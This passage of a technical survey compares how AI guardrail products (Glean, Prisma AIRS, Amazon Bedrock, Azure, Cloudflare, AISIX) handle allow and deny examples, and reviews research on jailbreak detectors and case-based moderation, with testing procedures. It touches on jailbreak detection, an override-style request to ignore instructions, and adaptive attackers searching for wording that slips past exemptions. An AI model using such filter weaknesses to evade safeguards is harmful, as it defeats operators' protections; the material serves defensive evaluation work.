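A query can also combine a safe activity with an unsafe one, such as asking for both the salary band and Maria's salary. Glean does not explain how it weighs the two parts. It says that SAFE activities "are excluded from restriction", which sounds like the override rule, but the system produces one rating for the whole topic.

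Administrators can enter such a query in a test panel, which shows the rating for each enabled topic and the reasoning behind it. The reasoning might show, for example, that the system treated "looking up a salary band" as permission to look up a salary. The panel ignores topics that are switched off, so before enabling a new topic, an administrator should probably set the system to only log violations.

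### Conflicting accounts of Prisma AIRS

Prisma AIRS is Palo Alto Networks' product for protecting AI applications. An operator describes a topic, then adds it to a security profile as either allowed or blocked. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage Applications, API Keys, Security Profiles, and Custom Topics* lists a maximum of 250 characters per description and five examples per topic.

A topic has no field for exceptions, so allow examples have to go into an allowed topic with its own description. An operator who blocks "taking over another person's account" could help R1 by allowing "recovering one's own account" and attaching A as an example.

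It is unclear whether this would work, because the official documentation does not say what happens when a request matches both topics. Palo Alto Networks' *Defend* explains how to add allowed and blocked topics but gives no order of precedence. Palo Alto Networks' *Use Cases* includes a single example, in which a text about Mars matches a blocked topic about space exploration and no allowed topic. The product blocks it, but it would do so under either the restricting rule or the override rule:

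| The request matches | Restricting rule | Override rule |
|---|---|---|
| only an allowed topic | passed | passed |
| only a blocked topic | blocked | blocked |
| both | blocked | passed |
| neither | blocked | passed |

Unofficial sources disagree about which topics take precedence. *Custom Topic Guardrails* (cdot65) claims that blocked topics do, whereas *prisma-airs-custom-topics* (scthornton, 2026) claims that allowed topics do and that they reduce false positives.

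The two developers also imply different results for requests that match neither list. cdot65's *Generate & Evaluate Custom Topic Guardrails* uses an allowed topic to limit a chatbot to the Houston Astros, a baseball team, so the product should flag everything else. Taken together, cdot65's guides describe the restricting rule, while scthornton's account fits the override rule.

Some indirect evidence suggests that allowed topics do restrict traffic. cdot65's *Guardrail Optimization* scores an allowed topic on prompts that should pass and prompts that the product should flag as off-topic. The topic's "coverage" is the share of correct results in whichever group does worse, and cdot65 puts it at 40% to 70% for typical allowed topics. If an allowed topic could only cancel blocks, nothing would flag an off-topic question about cricket, and coverage would be close to zero. Palo Alto Networks'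 *Define AI Content Boundaries with Custom Topic Guardrails* also describes keeping interactions within "acceptable or designated subject matter", which fits the restricting rule better.

This evidence is weak because cdot65 does not publish the prompts behind the coverage figures. The guide on the Houston Astros also recommends a second allowed topic on baseball in general to "catch" questions about other teams, but under the guide's own account of allowed topics, this second topic would let those questions through.

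An operator can settle this with two harmless requests, one that matches both an allowed and a blocked topic and one that matches neither. The scan report gives separate results for the allowed and blocked lists, so the operator can confirm that the first request matched both before interpreting the verdict. Both requests are necessary because a product could let allowed topics override blocked ones and still block everything outside the allowed topics.

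The word "allow" has another meaning in the same settings. The operator marks each topic as allowed or blocked, but also chooses Allow or Block as the action for the whole topic check. Palo Alto Networks explains that, for its malicious-code check, choosing Allow means a malicious verdict is ignored. If the topic check works the same way, an operator who chose Allow to permit one topic would stop enforcing all the blocked ones.

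Palo Alto Networks does not name the model that matches topics. scthornton calls it a machine-learning classifier and attributes 40% to 50% of its decision to the topic description, but cites no source. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Display Insights Using API Violations View*, the console cannot display the text that triggered a topic guardrail violation, so operators get little help with individual false positives. Glean's log entries include both the triggering text and the system's reasoning.

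### Amazon Bedrock and the advice against exceptions

Glean asks administrators to describe what a topic should not cover, but doing this in Prisma AIRS may be counterproductive. cdot65 reports that phrases such as "not X" do not work in allowed topics and often make matching worse, because they bring the description closer to the excluded subject. An allowed topic described as "recovering an account, but not someone else's" might therefore match more requests about other people's accounts. cdot65 also reports that descriptions under 100 characters consistently work better than longer ones, whereas scthornton recommends using the full 250 characters.

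AWS advises against any exceptions in Amazon Bedrock, its service for running language models. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* tells operators to give each denied topic a name and a definition of up to 200 characters. They can add up to five sample phrases, each up to 100 characters, to show what the filter should block. There is no field for allow examples, and DENY is the only topic type in the request format.

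In its guidance, AWS gives "All contents except medical information" as a definition to avoid, but does not explain why. Cao's results on negation suggest one possible reason, but they came from embedding models. AWS does not name the model that evaluates topics in Bedrock, and it may work differently.

AWS's example is a bank that wants to avoid giving investment advice. The sample definition covers "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations" about managing money for a return, and one sample phrase is a question about whether stocks are better than bonds. The filter might therefore block a customer who only asks what a bond is. The bank cannot list that question as an exception, but it has several alternatives.

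The bank could narrow the definition to "recommendations to buy, sell or hold a particular investment", which leaves explanations outside the topic without mentioning them. It should also replace the sample phrase about stocks and bonds, because that phrase closely resembles a question the bank now wants to answer. The narrower topic will miss some requests for advice, such as a question about how much of one's savings to invest.

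The same approach works for the running example. The description "Entering or taking over an account that belongs to another person" covers R2 but not R1, without an exception.

A guardrail can hold up to 30 denied topics, so an operator can replace a broad topic with several narrow ones that leave out the permitted requests. Forbidden requests that nobody thought to describe then get through too.

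An operator can set the guardrail to check responses but not prompts. The customer's question about bonds would then reach the model, and the guardrail would block the answer only if it belonged to the denied topic. However, the model would have to process every forbidden question, and an application that acts on a request before answering it may do harm before the guardrail checks the response.

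Bedrock can report a match and take no action. The operator's application can then decide whether to block the request, perhaps after checking that the user is a licensed adviser. This is in effect an override rule outside Bedrock, which the operator has to test and maintain. If the application fails to act on a report, the request goes through.

Narrow definitions can be hard to write. Netskope, whose custom topics also lack a field for safe examples, offers some help. Its *AI Guardrails Custom Topics* describes a check that rates each description as specific or generic, and recommends rewriting generic ones because they can match too many prompts.

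### Negative samples in Azure

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety accepts allow examples, which it calls negative samples, but uses them to train a model. An operator defines a custom category and supplies positive samples, which are texts that belong to it. Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (standard) API (preview)* recommends at least 50. Negative samples are optional, but Microsoft says they can help the model tell relevant content from irrelevant content.

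The operator marks each text in the training file as positive or negative, as Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (standard) API* shows. Microsoft's *Custom categories (preview)* gives a maximum of 5,000 positive samples and 10,000 samples in total, all in English. An operator could therefore supply far more legitimate requests than the five that Glean accepts.

This should help most when legitimate users phrase the same need in many ways. A hundred different questions about forgotten passwords give the model much more to learn from than A alone. But the improvement may not extend to requests that look different, as Shire and Kim found when they trained detectors on harmless but suspicious-looking prompts.

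A negative sample does not guarantee that the filter will allow even the sample's exact text, because a trained model can misclassify its own training data. Adding one can also change the verdict on unrelated requests, as retraining vLLM Semantic Router's classifier can.

Training is too slow for an urgent correction. Microsoft's *Quickstart*, which still describes the feature as a preview, gives a training time of about five to ten hours. The service returns only a yes or no for each text, not a score, so the operator can't make the filter stricter or more lenient by changing a threshold. Each change to the samples or the definition creates a new version of the category, and the application specifies which version to use. If new negative samples cause missed attacks, the operator can go back to the previous version.

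### What a described purpose can separate

Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites and applications, discloses more about its method. Its topic check uses a zero-shot classifier, a model that can apply a new category from its description without being trained on that category. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* limits descriptions to 50 characters and has no field for examples.

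Cloudflare advises operators to describe what a user is trying to do, and illustrates this with two prompts. The description "financial advice" matches both a question about investing in index funds and a remark that the finance team has finished its quarterly report. "Seeking financial advice" matches only the question. This is encouraging, but it is the vendor's own illustration, and Cloudflare provides no scores or test set with it. The two prompts are also fairly easy to tell apart, because they differ in subject as well as purpose.

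Requests that share a subject are harder to tell apart. In cdot65's example of a topic about committing fraud, the hardest prompts to classify are questions from people trying to avoid or report fraud. The sample output shows the product wrongly flagging a question about what a victim of identity theft should do, although cdot65 does not say whether the output comes from a real test. The reasoning-based filter's good result on XSTest is only limited evidence here, because XSTest covers general safety rather than topics an operator has described.

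The products compare as follows:

| Product | Written description | Deny examples | Allow examples | Disclosed about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glean restricted topics | 10 to 900 characters | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | shows its reasoning, no name given |
| Prisma AIRS | up to 250 characters | up to 5 per blocked topic | up to 5 per allowed topic | no name given |
| Amazon Bedrock denied topics | up to 200 characters | up to 5 | none | no name given |
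| Azure custom categories | a definition | 50 to 5,000 | optional, 10,000 samples in total | trained on the operator's samples |
| Cloudflare custom topics | 2 to 50 characters | none | none | zero-shot classifier |

A described purpose can help with R3 if the request contains a clue. Suppose R3 is presented as account recovery but mentions that the account is in someone else's name. Its similarity to A could still be 0.82, because most of the wording is about recovery. If the system applies the description "entering an account that belongs to another person", that description is a reason to give the detail about the name much more weight.

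If R3 contains no such clue, the description cannot help. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for help with a locked account, and 990 of them own the account. A filter that sees only the text cannot tell the owners from the other 10, even with better examples or a better model. Blocking the request produces 990 false positives, and passing it produces 10 false negatives.

The same problem affects any SAFE activity that refers to the user's role or motive, such as "a security researcher testing the company's own systems", because anyone can claim to be a security researcher. An operator who needs this kind of exception should rely on something the user cannot simply assert, such as a login, although a stolen login would defeat this check. For example, Cloudflare describes a policy that stops most employees from requesting personal data but permits the human resources team to do so.

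Operators can also write SAFE activities for help that is useful only to the rightful owner. For example, an assistant can tell anyone to request a reset link if the link always goes to the owner's registered address. A thief would gain little from that answer, so the filter does not have to determine whether the user really owns the account.

### Why the exempted region can no longer be calculated

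With the similarity-based override rule, an operator can calculate whether an allow example would exempt the exact text of a deny example. Operators can't do this for examples attached to a topic description, because these vendors publish neither a formula nor a similarity threshold for an individual example. In Glean, an administrator can't tell from reading a SAFE activity which other queries it will exempt.

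The margin rule also guaranteed that adding an allow example wouldn't cause a new block. Glean's description doesn't support the same guarantee for SAFE activities. If a model reads the topic description and all the activities together, a new activity could change how it interprets the others. Adding "looking up the published salary band for a job" might usefully clarify that individual salaries are forbidden, but it might also lead the system to block a question about the user's own salary.

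Operators have to test actual requests instead of relying on a calculation. For each SAFE activity, they can try several legitimate phrasings and some forbidden requests on the same subject, then repeat the whole set whenever they change the topic. Repeating only the request that prompted the change would miss new errors elsewhere.

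## What experiments show about using benign and malicious examples together

None of the studies in this section fully isolates the effect of allow examples. That would require adding them to a filter while keeping its deny examples, embedding model and thresholds fixed, and counting false positives and missed attacks before and after. Some studies add malicious examples to a detector that had only harmless ones, some add both kinds at once, and one changes the labels of stored cases. Their results are still useful evidence, and in several studies, how the filter represents a text matters at least as much as which examples it stores.

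### Detectors that learn only from harmless examples

A detector can learn what normal prompts look like and flag anything that deviates from them, much like a gateway with an allow list and no deny list. JailDAM, a jailbreak detector from 2025, works this way for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input and rebuild it. The network rebuilds unfamiliar inputs less accurately than familiar ones, so JailDAM flags inputs with a large rebuilding error.

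In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues tested JailDAM in its original, simplified setup, then added harmless prompts from other fields, such as questions about medical images.

| Test | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| With unfamiliar harmless prompts | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

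AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that were flagged. JailDAM still caught almost 95% of the attacks in the second test, but about 43 of every 100 prompts it flagged were harmless. Precision may have fallen partly because the test had more harmless prompts, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on that number, also fell sharply.

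The detector makes this mistake because it measures only how unfamiliar a prompt is. An attack and a question about an X-ray can be equally far from the training data and so get the same score. A restricting rule makes the same mistake with R4, the translation request in the running example.

The original test is also too easy because its harmless test prompts come from the same dataset as the training prompts. A detector can do well by recognising the dataset, even if it is poor at recognising harm. Hua and colleagues scored prompts only by their distance from 414 harmless training prompts, measured in a vision-language model's internal representations, and reached an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM.

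### How contrastive scoring works

Representational Contrastive Scoring, the method that Hua and colleagues propose, uses malicious samples as well as harmless ones. It scores a prompt by whether it lies closer to the first or the second, much as vLLM Semantic Router does. The main difference is what the two systems compare. The router compares text embeddings from a separate model, whereas this method uses numbers that the protected vision-language model computes while it processes the prompt. It works in these steps:

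1. The developers choose one of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. They measure how well each layer separates harmless from malicious prompts in pairs with nearly the same wording. In one pair, "snipe" means finding bargains in an online shop in one prompt and attacking a person in the other. The middle layers work best.
2. The detector reads the chosen layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. This gives a list of about 4,096 numbers.
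3. A small network reduces the list to 256 numbers. The developers train this network to keep prompts from the same dataset together and to push the average harmless prompt away from the average malicious one.
4. The detector compares the result with the samples of both kinds and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The developers set the threshold on a part of the training data that they held back.

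The method has two versions, which differ in how they measure distance. The nearest-neighbour version scales each list to length 1 and computes:

score(x) = distance to the 50th nearest harmless sample − distance to the 50th nearest malicious sample

A prompt with distances of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.3, so it is closer to the malicious samples. Using the 50th nearest sample makes the score less sensitive to one odd or mislabelled sample, but it also weakens each allow example. Adding a harmless sample can reduce the first distance no further than the distance of the previous 49th nearest sample. An operator might therefore need dozens of similar examples to release R1, where the router needs one. A badly chosen example would also do less damage.

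The other version treats each dataset as a cloud of points with a centre μ and a spread Σ. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the shape of the cloud into account:

distance(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Suppose a cloud's typical spread is 4 units in one direction and 1 unit in another. A point 4 units from the centre then has a distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction, where such points are common, and 4 if it lies in the second, where they are rare. The score is the distance to the nearest harmless cloud minus the distance to the nearest malicious cloud.

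In the nearest-neighbour version, adding a harmless sample cannot raise any score if everything else stays fixed, so it cannot cause a new block. The router has the same guarantee. In the Mahalanobis version, a new harmless sample changes the centre and spread of its cloud, which can move the cloud away from some legitimate prompts and raise their scores. Retraining the small network would remove the guarantee from the nearest-neighbour version too.

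### What the contrastive tests found

For the main test, Hua and colleagues used equal numbers of harmless and malicious prompts from several sources, some with images and some with text only. They trained on about 2,000 samples. They used two families of attack from one large jailbreak collection for training and a third family only for testing, so that the detectors faced an unfamiliar method. They ran each version of their own method 20 times with different random starting points. The last five rows below show results from tests with LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and the two contrastive versions use its 16th layer.

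| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM with malicious samples added | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| GradSafe | 96.9% | 64.9% | 0.754 |
| HiddenDetect | 79.9% | 16.8% | 0.901 |
| JailGuard | 86.0% | 35.3% | 0.778 |
| Contrastive, nearest-neighbour | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |

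The first two rows give the most informative comparison for allow and deny examples. Both detectors use the same general-purpose embeddings from a model called CLIP. The second adds another autoencoder, trained on malicious data, and scores a prompt by the difference between the two rebuilding errors. It caught 22.8 percentage points more of the attacks but blocked only 2.7 points fewer of the harmless prompts. At these thresholds, the malicious samples mainly improved detection.

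This comparison measures the effect of adding deny examples to a detector that had only allow examples. An operator with too many false positives usually starts with deny examples and needs to know the effect of adding allow examples. The main comparison doesn't include a version trained only on malicious data, which would have been the right starting point. The other rows isolate the effect of adding examples even less well, because those detectors differ in both their numerical inputs and how they calculate a score.

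The false-positive rates also varied a lot. The nearest-neighbour version averaged 10.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Hua and colleagues suspect that their small network has too many parameters for 2,000 samples. When they replaced LLaVA with Qwen2.5-VL, the two versions blocked an average of 17.8% to 25.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the layer.

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even with the best average, most of the requests a filter blocked would be legitimate. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, a filter with the rates in the table would catch 94 of them and block about 1,000 legitimate requests. Operators can choose a stricter threshold for blocking, and Hua and colleagues suggest one that blocks fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. They expect detection to remain high because the AUROC is close to 0.99. But AUROC is an average over all thresholds, so it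 doesn't determine how many attacks that threshold would catch.

These results don't carry over directly to the gateways, because a gateway in front of a hosted model usually has no access to the model's internal numbers. An operator who runs the model can use them, and the detector adds only about 4% to 5.5% to the time the model takes to process a prompt.

General-purpose embeddings did much worse in another part of the test. Hua and colleagues used the malicious and harmless samples to train classifiers on embeddings from FLAVA, a model for text and images. One classifier caught 37.6% of attacks and blocked 18% of harmless prompts, while another caught 97.4% but blocked 72.9%. Their AUROC values were 0.617 and 0.598, not far above chance, so having both kinds of example was not enough. Some general-purpose embeddings can do better (CLIP's AUROC was 0.915), but neither FLAVA nor CLIP is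 the kind of text embedding model that API7 tested, so results for a gateway could differ.

In a smaller experiment, Hua and colleagues tested their detectors on conversations in which each message looks fairly harmless but the requests become steadily more malicious. With no training samples of this kind, both versions failed to detect them. With 5 to 10 samples, detection improved greatly, and performance on the original data stayed reliable. The experiment varied only the number of malicious samples. An equivalent test for an allow list would add 5 to 10 harmless samples on an unfamiliar subject and measure how many related false positives disappear.

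### An averaged allow list for export-control questions

*Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* is closer to what the gateways do because it uses ordinary text embeddings. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi built filters for a Japanese assistant that answers questions about export controls. The filters were meant to refuse unrelated questions before the operator paid for a language model to answer them.

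They had 86 questions about export controls and took another 86 from a collection of unrelated or dangerous prompts. With these they built two filters:

- The centroid filter averages the embeddings of the 86 relevant questions. It refuses a request if its cosine similarity to that average is below a threshold. The unrelated questions serve only to set the threshold.
- The support vector machine (SVM) learns a flat boundary between the two groups and refuses any request that falls on the unrelated side.

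The centroid filter is a restricting rule with one averaged allow example. Comparing it with the SVM doesn't isolate the effect of allow examples, because both filters use the same 86 relevant questions. The filters differ in their decision method and, as a result, in the role of the unrelated questions.

Rzepka and colleagues tested robustness by placing one to five randomly chosen export-control terms in front of 336 unrelated questions and counting how many questions each filter still refused. The study covers five embedding models, one trained only on Japanese.

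| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (Japanese and English) | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| BERT (Japanese only) | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid filter is more robust than the SVM, but their figures support this for only one of the five models, bge-multilingual-gemma2. With each of the other four, the SVM refused more of these 336 questions at every number of added terms. Results were similar on a second set of 34 questions, except that the centroid filter also did better with the Japanese-only model when the question had four or five added terms.

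They explain the exception by saying that export-control questions form a tight group in that model's embeddings, so extra terms push a question away from the centre. If so, extra terms might also push away a legitimate question that mentions several controlled items. The study reports no refusal rate for legitimate questions, so its results cannot rule this out. The paper once calls its measure "refusal precision", but it is the share of unrelated questions that the filter refuses, so a filter that refused everything would score 100%.

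The same gap affects the language test. Rzepka and colleagues translated the 34 unrelated questions into English and ran them through the filters built from Japanese examples. The centroid filter refused between 79% and 100% of them, depending on the model, and the SVM refused 97% or 100%. A model that placed all English text far from all Japanese text would produce similarly high refusal rates, but the filter would then also refuse legitimate questions in English. This may be happening with the Japanese-only model, since both filters refused every translated question when using it. Rzepka and colleagues also find its perfect score less surprising than a multilingual model's.

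Averaging can also make a filter refuse valid requests when an assistant handles more than one subject. If two allow examples have a similarity of s, each has a similarity of √((1 + s) / 2) to their average. For s = 0.2 this is about 0.77, so a centroid filter with an allow threshold of 0.80 would refuse an exact copy of either example. AISIX and the other gateways avoid this problem by comparing a request with each example separately.

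### Class-RAG: a language model that reads both kinds of example

Another way to combine the examples is to give them to a language model. An early example from content moderation research is Meta's *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which keeps a library of 3,484 prompts labelled safe and 3,566 labelled unsafe, with a short explanation for each. For each new prompt, the system finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, and adds them to the input of a version of Llama 3 that Meta trained for this task. The model then estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

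To test how far the examples steer the model, Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the library, removed the explanations and ran the same test prompts again. The model changed its answer to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the prompts that were actually safe, but changed its answer to "safe" for only 12.29% of those that were actually unsafe. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training and list better use of safe examples as future work.

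This result means that a mislabelled allow example is less likely to let a forbidden request through than it would be under the override rule. But a correct one may also fail to get a legitimate request that looks dangerous accepted, which is the purpose of allow examples. The experiment doesn't measure that case directly. Its unsafe prompts were in fact unsafe, so the model was right to disregard the labels, and it might follow a safe example more readily when a prompt is ambiguous.

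Retrieving more examples improved results on I2P++, a test set unlike the system's training data. The average score, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.303 with no examples to 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight. Chen and colleagues always added equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so the gain could come from either kind.

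The same problem affects their test of a larger library. Adding 991 safe and 700 unsafe examples from two other datasets raised the score on I2P++ from 0.235 to 0.677. All the safe prompts in I2P++ are captions from a public image collection, and the unsafe prompts come from a different source. The added examples came from the same sources, so some of the improvement may reflect the style of the captions. An operator whose safe and unsafe requests come from the same users should probably expect a smaller improvement.

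Retrieval also helped somewhat with altered text. Chen and colleagues applied eight automatic changes, including typing errors, extra punctuation and merged words. Averaged over the original and altered prompts, the system scored 0.938, compared with 0.908 for the same base model trained without retrieved examples. On a second test set, the difference was only 0.005. These comparisons measure the effect of adding the whole retrieval system, so they again don't separate the effect of safe examples from that of unsafe ones.

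### CaseLaw: labelled examples that vote

A more recent system makes the final decision without a language model. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system for the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu that classifies posts that may stir up hostility between men and women as safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. The system retrieves the 16 stored cases most similar to a post. Each case votes for its own label, but only if the post's similarity to it reaches a threshold specific to that case. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one whose voting cases have the higher average similarity wins. If no case votes, a person reviews the post.

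Safe cases act as allow examples here, but matching one doesn't automatically cancel a deny match. Suppose D and A are the only stored cases, with their thresholds still at 0.65 and 0.80. R1 gets one vote from each and passes because the higher score breaks the tie, and its score is 0.84 for A and 0.68 for D. R3 passes in the same way, with 0.82 for A and 0.72 for D. R2 gets a vote only from D and stays blocked, while R4 gets no votes and goes to a person. If the operator had stored two more deny examples that R1 matched, R1 would be blocked by three votes to one. An allow example therefore has less effect where the operator has stored many similar deny examples.

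Lu and colleagues tested the effect of rule changes by introducing four exemptions, including ones for legal information and for factual discussion of one individual. The exemptions changed the correct labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in their collection without changing the posts. CaseLaw adapted when moderators relabelled the affected cases in its library. The table gives the share of safe posts that each system labelled safe.

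| System | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with updated labels | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| Class-RAG | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 85.0% | 67.5% |
| Language model with an unchanged case library | 72.2% | 62.1% |

Changing a case's label from risky to safe is the closest these studies come to turning a deny example into an allow example. After the change, CaseLaw failed to recognise 12% of safe posts, compared with 30.7% for Class-RAG. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new labels. The last system in the table has an unchanged library, but it also uses a language model to decide, while CaseLaw uses votes. Running CaseLaw with the old labels would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the decision method, but Lu and colleagues report no such run. They also don't say whether they updated Class-RAG's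 library.

They do isolate some other properties of a case library. One test changed only the balance between labels, keeping the total at 40,000 cases. In the table below, the second column is the average F1 score over the four labels, and the third is the share of posts correctly classified for the worst-performing label.

| Largest group compared with smallest | Average F1 | Worst label |
|---|---|---|
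| equal | 83.8% | 76.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 81.8% | 71.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 76.5% | 63.7% |
| 8 to 1 | 69.3% | 51.4% |

An unbalanced library does badly because the more common labels tend to outvote the others. A system that votes this way, with hundreds of deny examples and a handful of allow examples, is likely to block many legitimate requests. The test doesn't show how large this effect would be, because the total number of examples was fixed and adding examples of one label meant removing examples of others. It also provides little evidence about the router, which uses only the nearest example of each kind.

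Variety mattered about as much as balance. When three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library, the F1 score fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. Adding ten slight rewordings of the same complaint may therefore achieve little. The score also rose with library size, from 64.0% for 1,000 cases to 83.8% for 40,000. Even the smaller library is far larger than the two to five examples that Glean accepts.

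The most relevant result for semantic prompt filters concerns the text that the system embeds. Before computing an embedding, CaseLaw uses a model called NoteCap to extract the suspicious phrases, the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. In a test with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, Lu and colleagues compared this with embedding the original text, using the same embedding model:

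| Text that the system embeds | Safe posts recognised | Unsafe posts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| original post | 68.8% | 64.6% |
| summary by a language model | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| NoteCap extract | 88.0% | 85.2% |

The better representation reduced both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold normally cannot do. Lu and colleagues call the system "training-free" because a change of policy requires no retraining, but preparing the representation first required training NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts. They also built and tested the system on posts from their own platform, so the gain could be smaller for short requests to an assistant.

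Examples can also make moderation worse when a language model reads them directly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested several models on randomly selected posts, of which human annotators flagged only 2.4%. Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% of the posts with the study's "prototypical" examples and 55.1% with its "contextual" ones. Llama 4's rate rose from 23.1% to 49.2%, while Gemini 3.5's stayed below 6% with both. The experiment changed the kind of example, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding harmless ones. But it shows that the choice of examples can roughly double one model's false positives and hardly affect another's.

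### Attackers who adapt

None of these studies tests a commercial allow list against attackers who adapt to it by revising refused requests. Rzepka and colleagues chose the added terms at random, Chen and colleagues altered the text automatically, and Hua and colleagues held back one family of attacks for the test. None of the three tested adaptive attackers. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated adaptive attacks and reports that 18% succeeded, but its detector has no allow list written by an operator.

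This gap matters more for allow examples than for deny examples. Tests that change the wording at random measure only how often a forbidden request happens to fall within an exempted region, whereas a persistent attacker can search for wording that puts it there. The refusal rates in this section therefore probably overstate how well a similar filter would resist such an attacker.

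## Testing an allow example before it takes effect

An operator can learn a lot about a new allow example before it affects any user. API7 has published a test procedure for its AISIX gateway, and the developer cdot65 has published one for Prisma AIRS. Both test a whole policy, so an operator has to adapt them to measure the effect of a single example.

### Scoring samples, then live traffic

*AISIX 1.0.0* describes three requests to a support assistant. One customer asks how to reset a password, a caller tells the assistant to ignore its instructions, and another customer quotes that command while reporting a suspected attack. The operator wants to serve the first and refuse the second. The third contains the text of the second, so the operator should decide how to treat it before choosing a threshold.

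For the cloud version of AISIX, *Semantic Screening Guardrails* sets out this procedure:

1. The operator disables the policy and enters sample requests in the test panel, which shows the scores and the verdict for each.
2. The operator sets the thresholds from these scores, saves the policy and runs the samples again. The panel ignores unsaved changes.
3. The operator switches the policy to monitor mode and enables it. Real requests now pass, and the log records which ones the policy would have blocked.
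4. When the logged scores support the thresholds, the operator switches the policy to blocking.

The open-source version has no test panel, so its operators start in monitor mode with a placeholder threshold.

The deny and allow thresholds need separate calibration because a higher deny threshold spares legitimate requests that resemble a deny example, while a lower allow threshold admits those that only loosely resemble an allow example. When API7 compared embedding models, it chose the lowest deny threshold, in steps of 0.01, that refused at most 5% of the harmless requests. An operator could similarly set the allow threshold to the highest value that still admits, say, 99% of the legitimate requests. That works for a restricting rule like the one in AISIX. Under an override rule, a lower allow threshold also lets through more forbidden requests, so the operator has to count those too.

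If a log records no blocks, the threshold may be slightly too high, or the policy may not be running at all. According to *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, some policies created before version 1.0.0 had an empty value in a required field. The dashboard showed them as active, but the gateway could not load them, so they screened nothing. AISIX therefore logs a score for every request it screens, including those that pass.

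Monitoring should also end at some point, and *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* (Lin, 2026) suggests criteria for leaving monitor mode, including a representative sample from each application, a reviewed false-positive rate and an owner for every expected exception.

*Guardrail Policy Behavior* explains that content passes unchanged in monitor mode, so switching a live policy to that mode would suspend its protection during the test. It is safer to leave the live policy in force and attach a copy, in monitor mode, that contains the new example. The copy has to run first because AISIX stops at the first policy that blocks a request. If the copy ran second, it would never score the requests that the live policy blocks, which are the ones a new allow example might let through.

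### The Prisma AIRS loop

cdot65's command-line tool tests a topic against a file of labelled prompts. Each line gives a prompt, says whether it belongs to the topic, and says whether the operator is blocking or allowing that topic. The tool sends the prompts to Prisma AIRS and reports two rates:

true-positive rate = prompts correctly flagged / all prompts that should be flagged

true-negative rate = prompts correctly passed / all prompts that should pass

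Coverage is the lower of the two, so it would be zero for a filter that blocked everything. cdot65 reports this result for custom blocked topics on subjects such as explosives, where the product's built-in checks seem to override the operator's definition and block unrelated prompts too.

The operator measures the unmodified security profile, changes the topic, and measures again. If the result improves, the operator keeps the change; otherwise, the operator returns to the best earlier version. An AI coding agent can run this loop unattended and stops after five rejected changes in a row. Prisma AIRS CLI's *Metrics & Evaluation* also defines a count of "regressions", which are prompts that the filter used to classify correctly but now gets wrong. This count is useful for testing an allow example because coverage can stay the same when the filter fixes one error and introduces another.

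cdot65 works through two topics. The first is a blocked topic on committing financial fraud. In the sample output, the filter flags 38 of 40 fraudulent prompts and passes 39 of 40 legitimate ones, for a true-positive rate of 95% and a true-negative rate of 97.5%. The second is the allowed topic on the Houston Astros, for which cdot65 gives no result. The typical coverage of 40% to 70% for allowed topics means that the filter gets between 30% and 60% of the prompts wrong in the worse of the two groups.

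Even if the fraud figures come from a real test, 40 prompts per group is a small sample. With 38 of 40 flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the true-positive rate is about 83% to 99%. Palo Alto Networks' targets for custom topics are at most 0.1% incorrect blocks and at most 10% incorrect passes. Forty legitimate prompts are far too few to check the 0.1% target.

A larger problem is that the loop uses the same file to choose a definition and to score it. Suppose an agent tries ten definitions, each of which would catch 90% of forbidden prompts in the long run. If their errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them catches 38 or more of the 40 in the file. The agent would keep that definition and report a catch rate of at least 95%, although it is no better than the others. Errors on a shared file are partly correlated, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate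 it.

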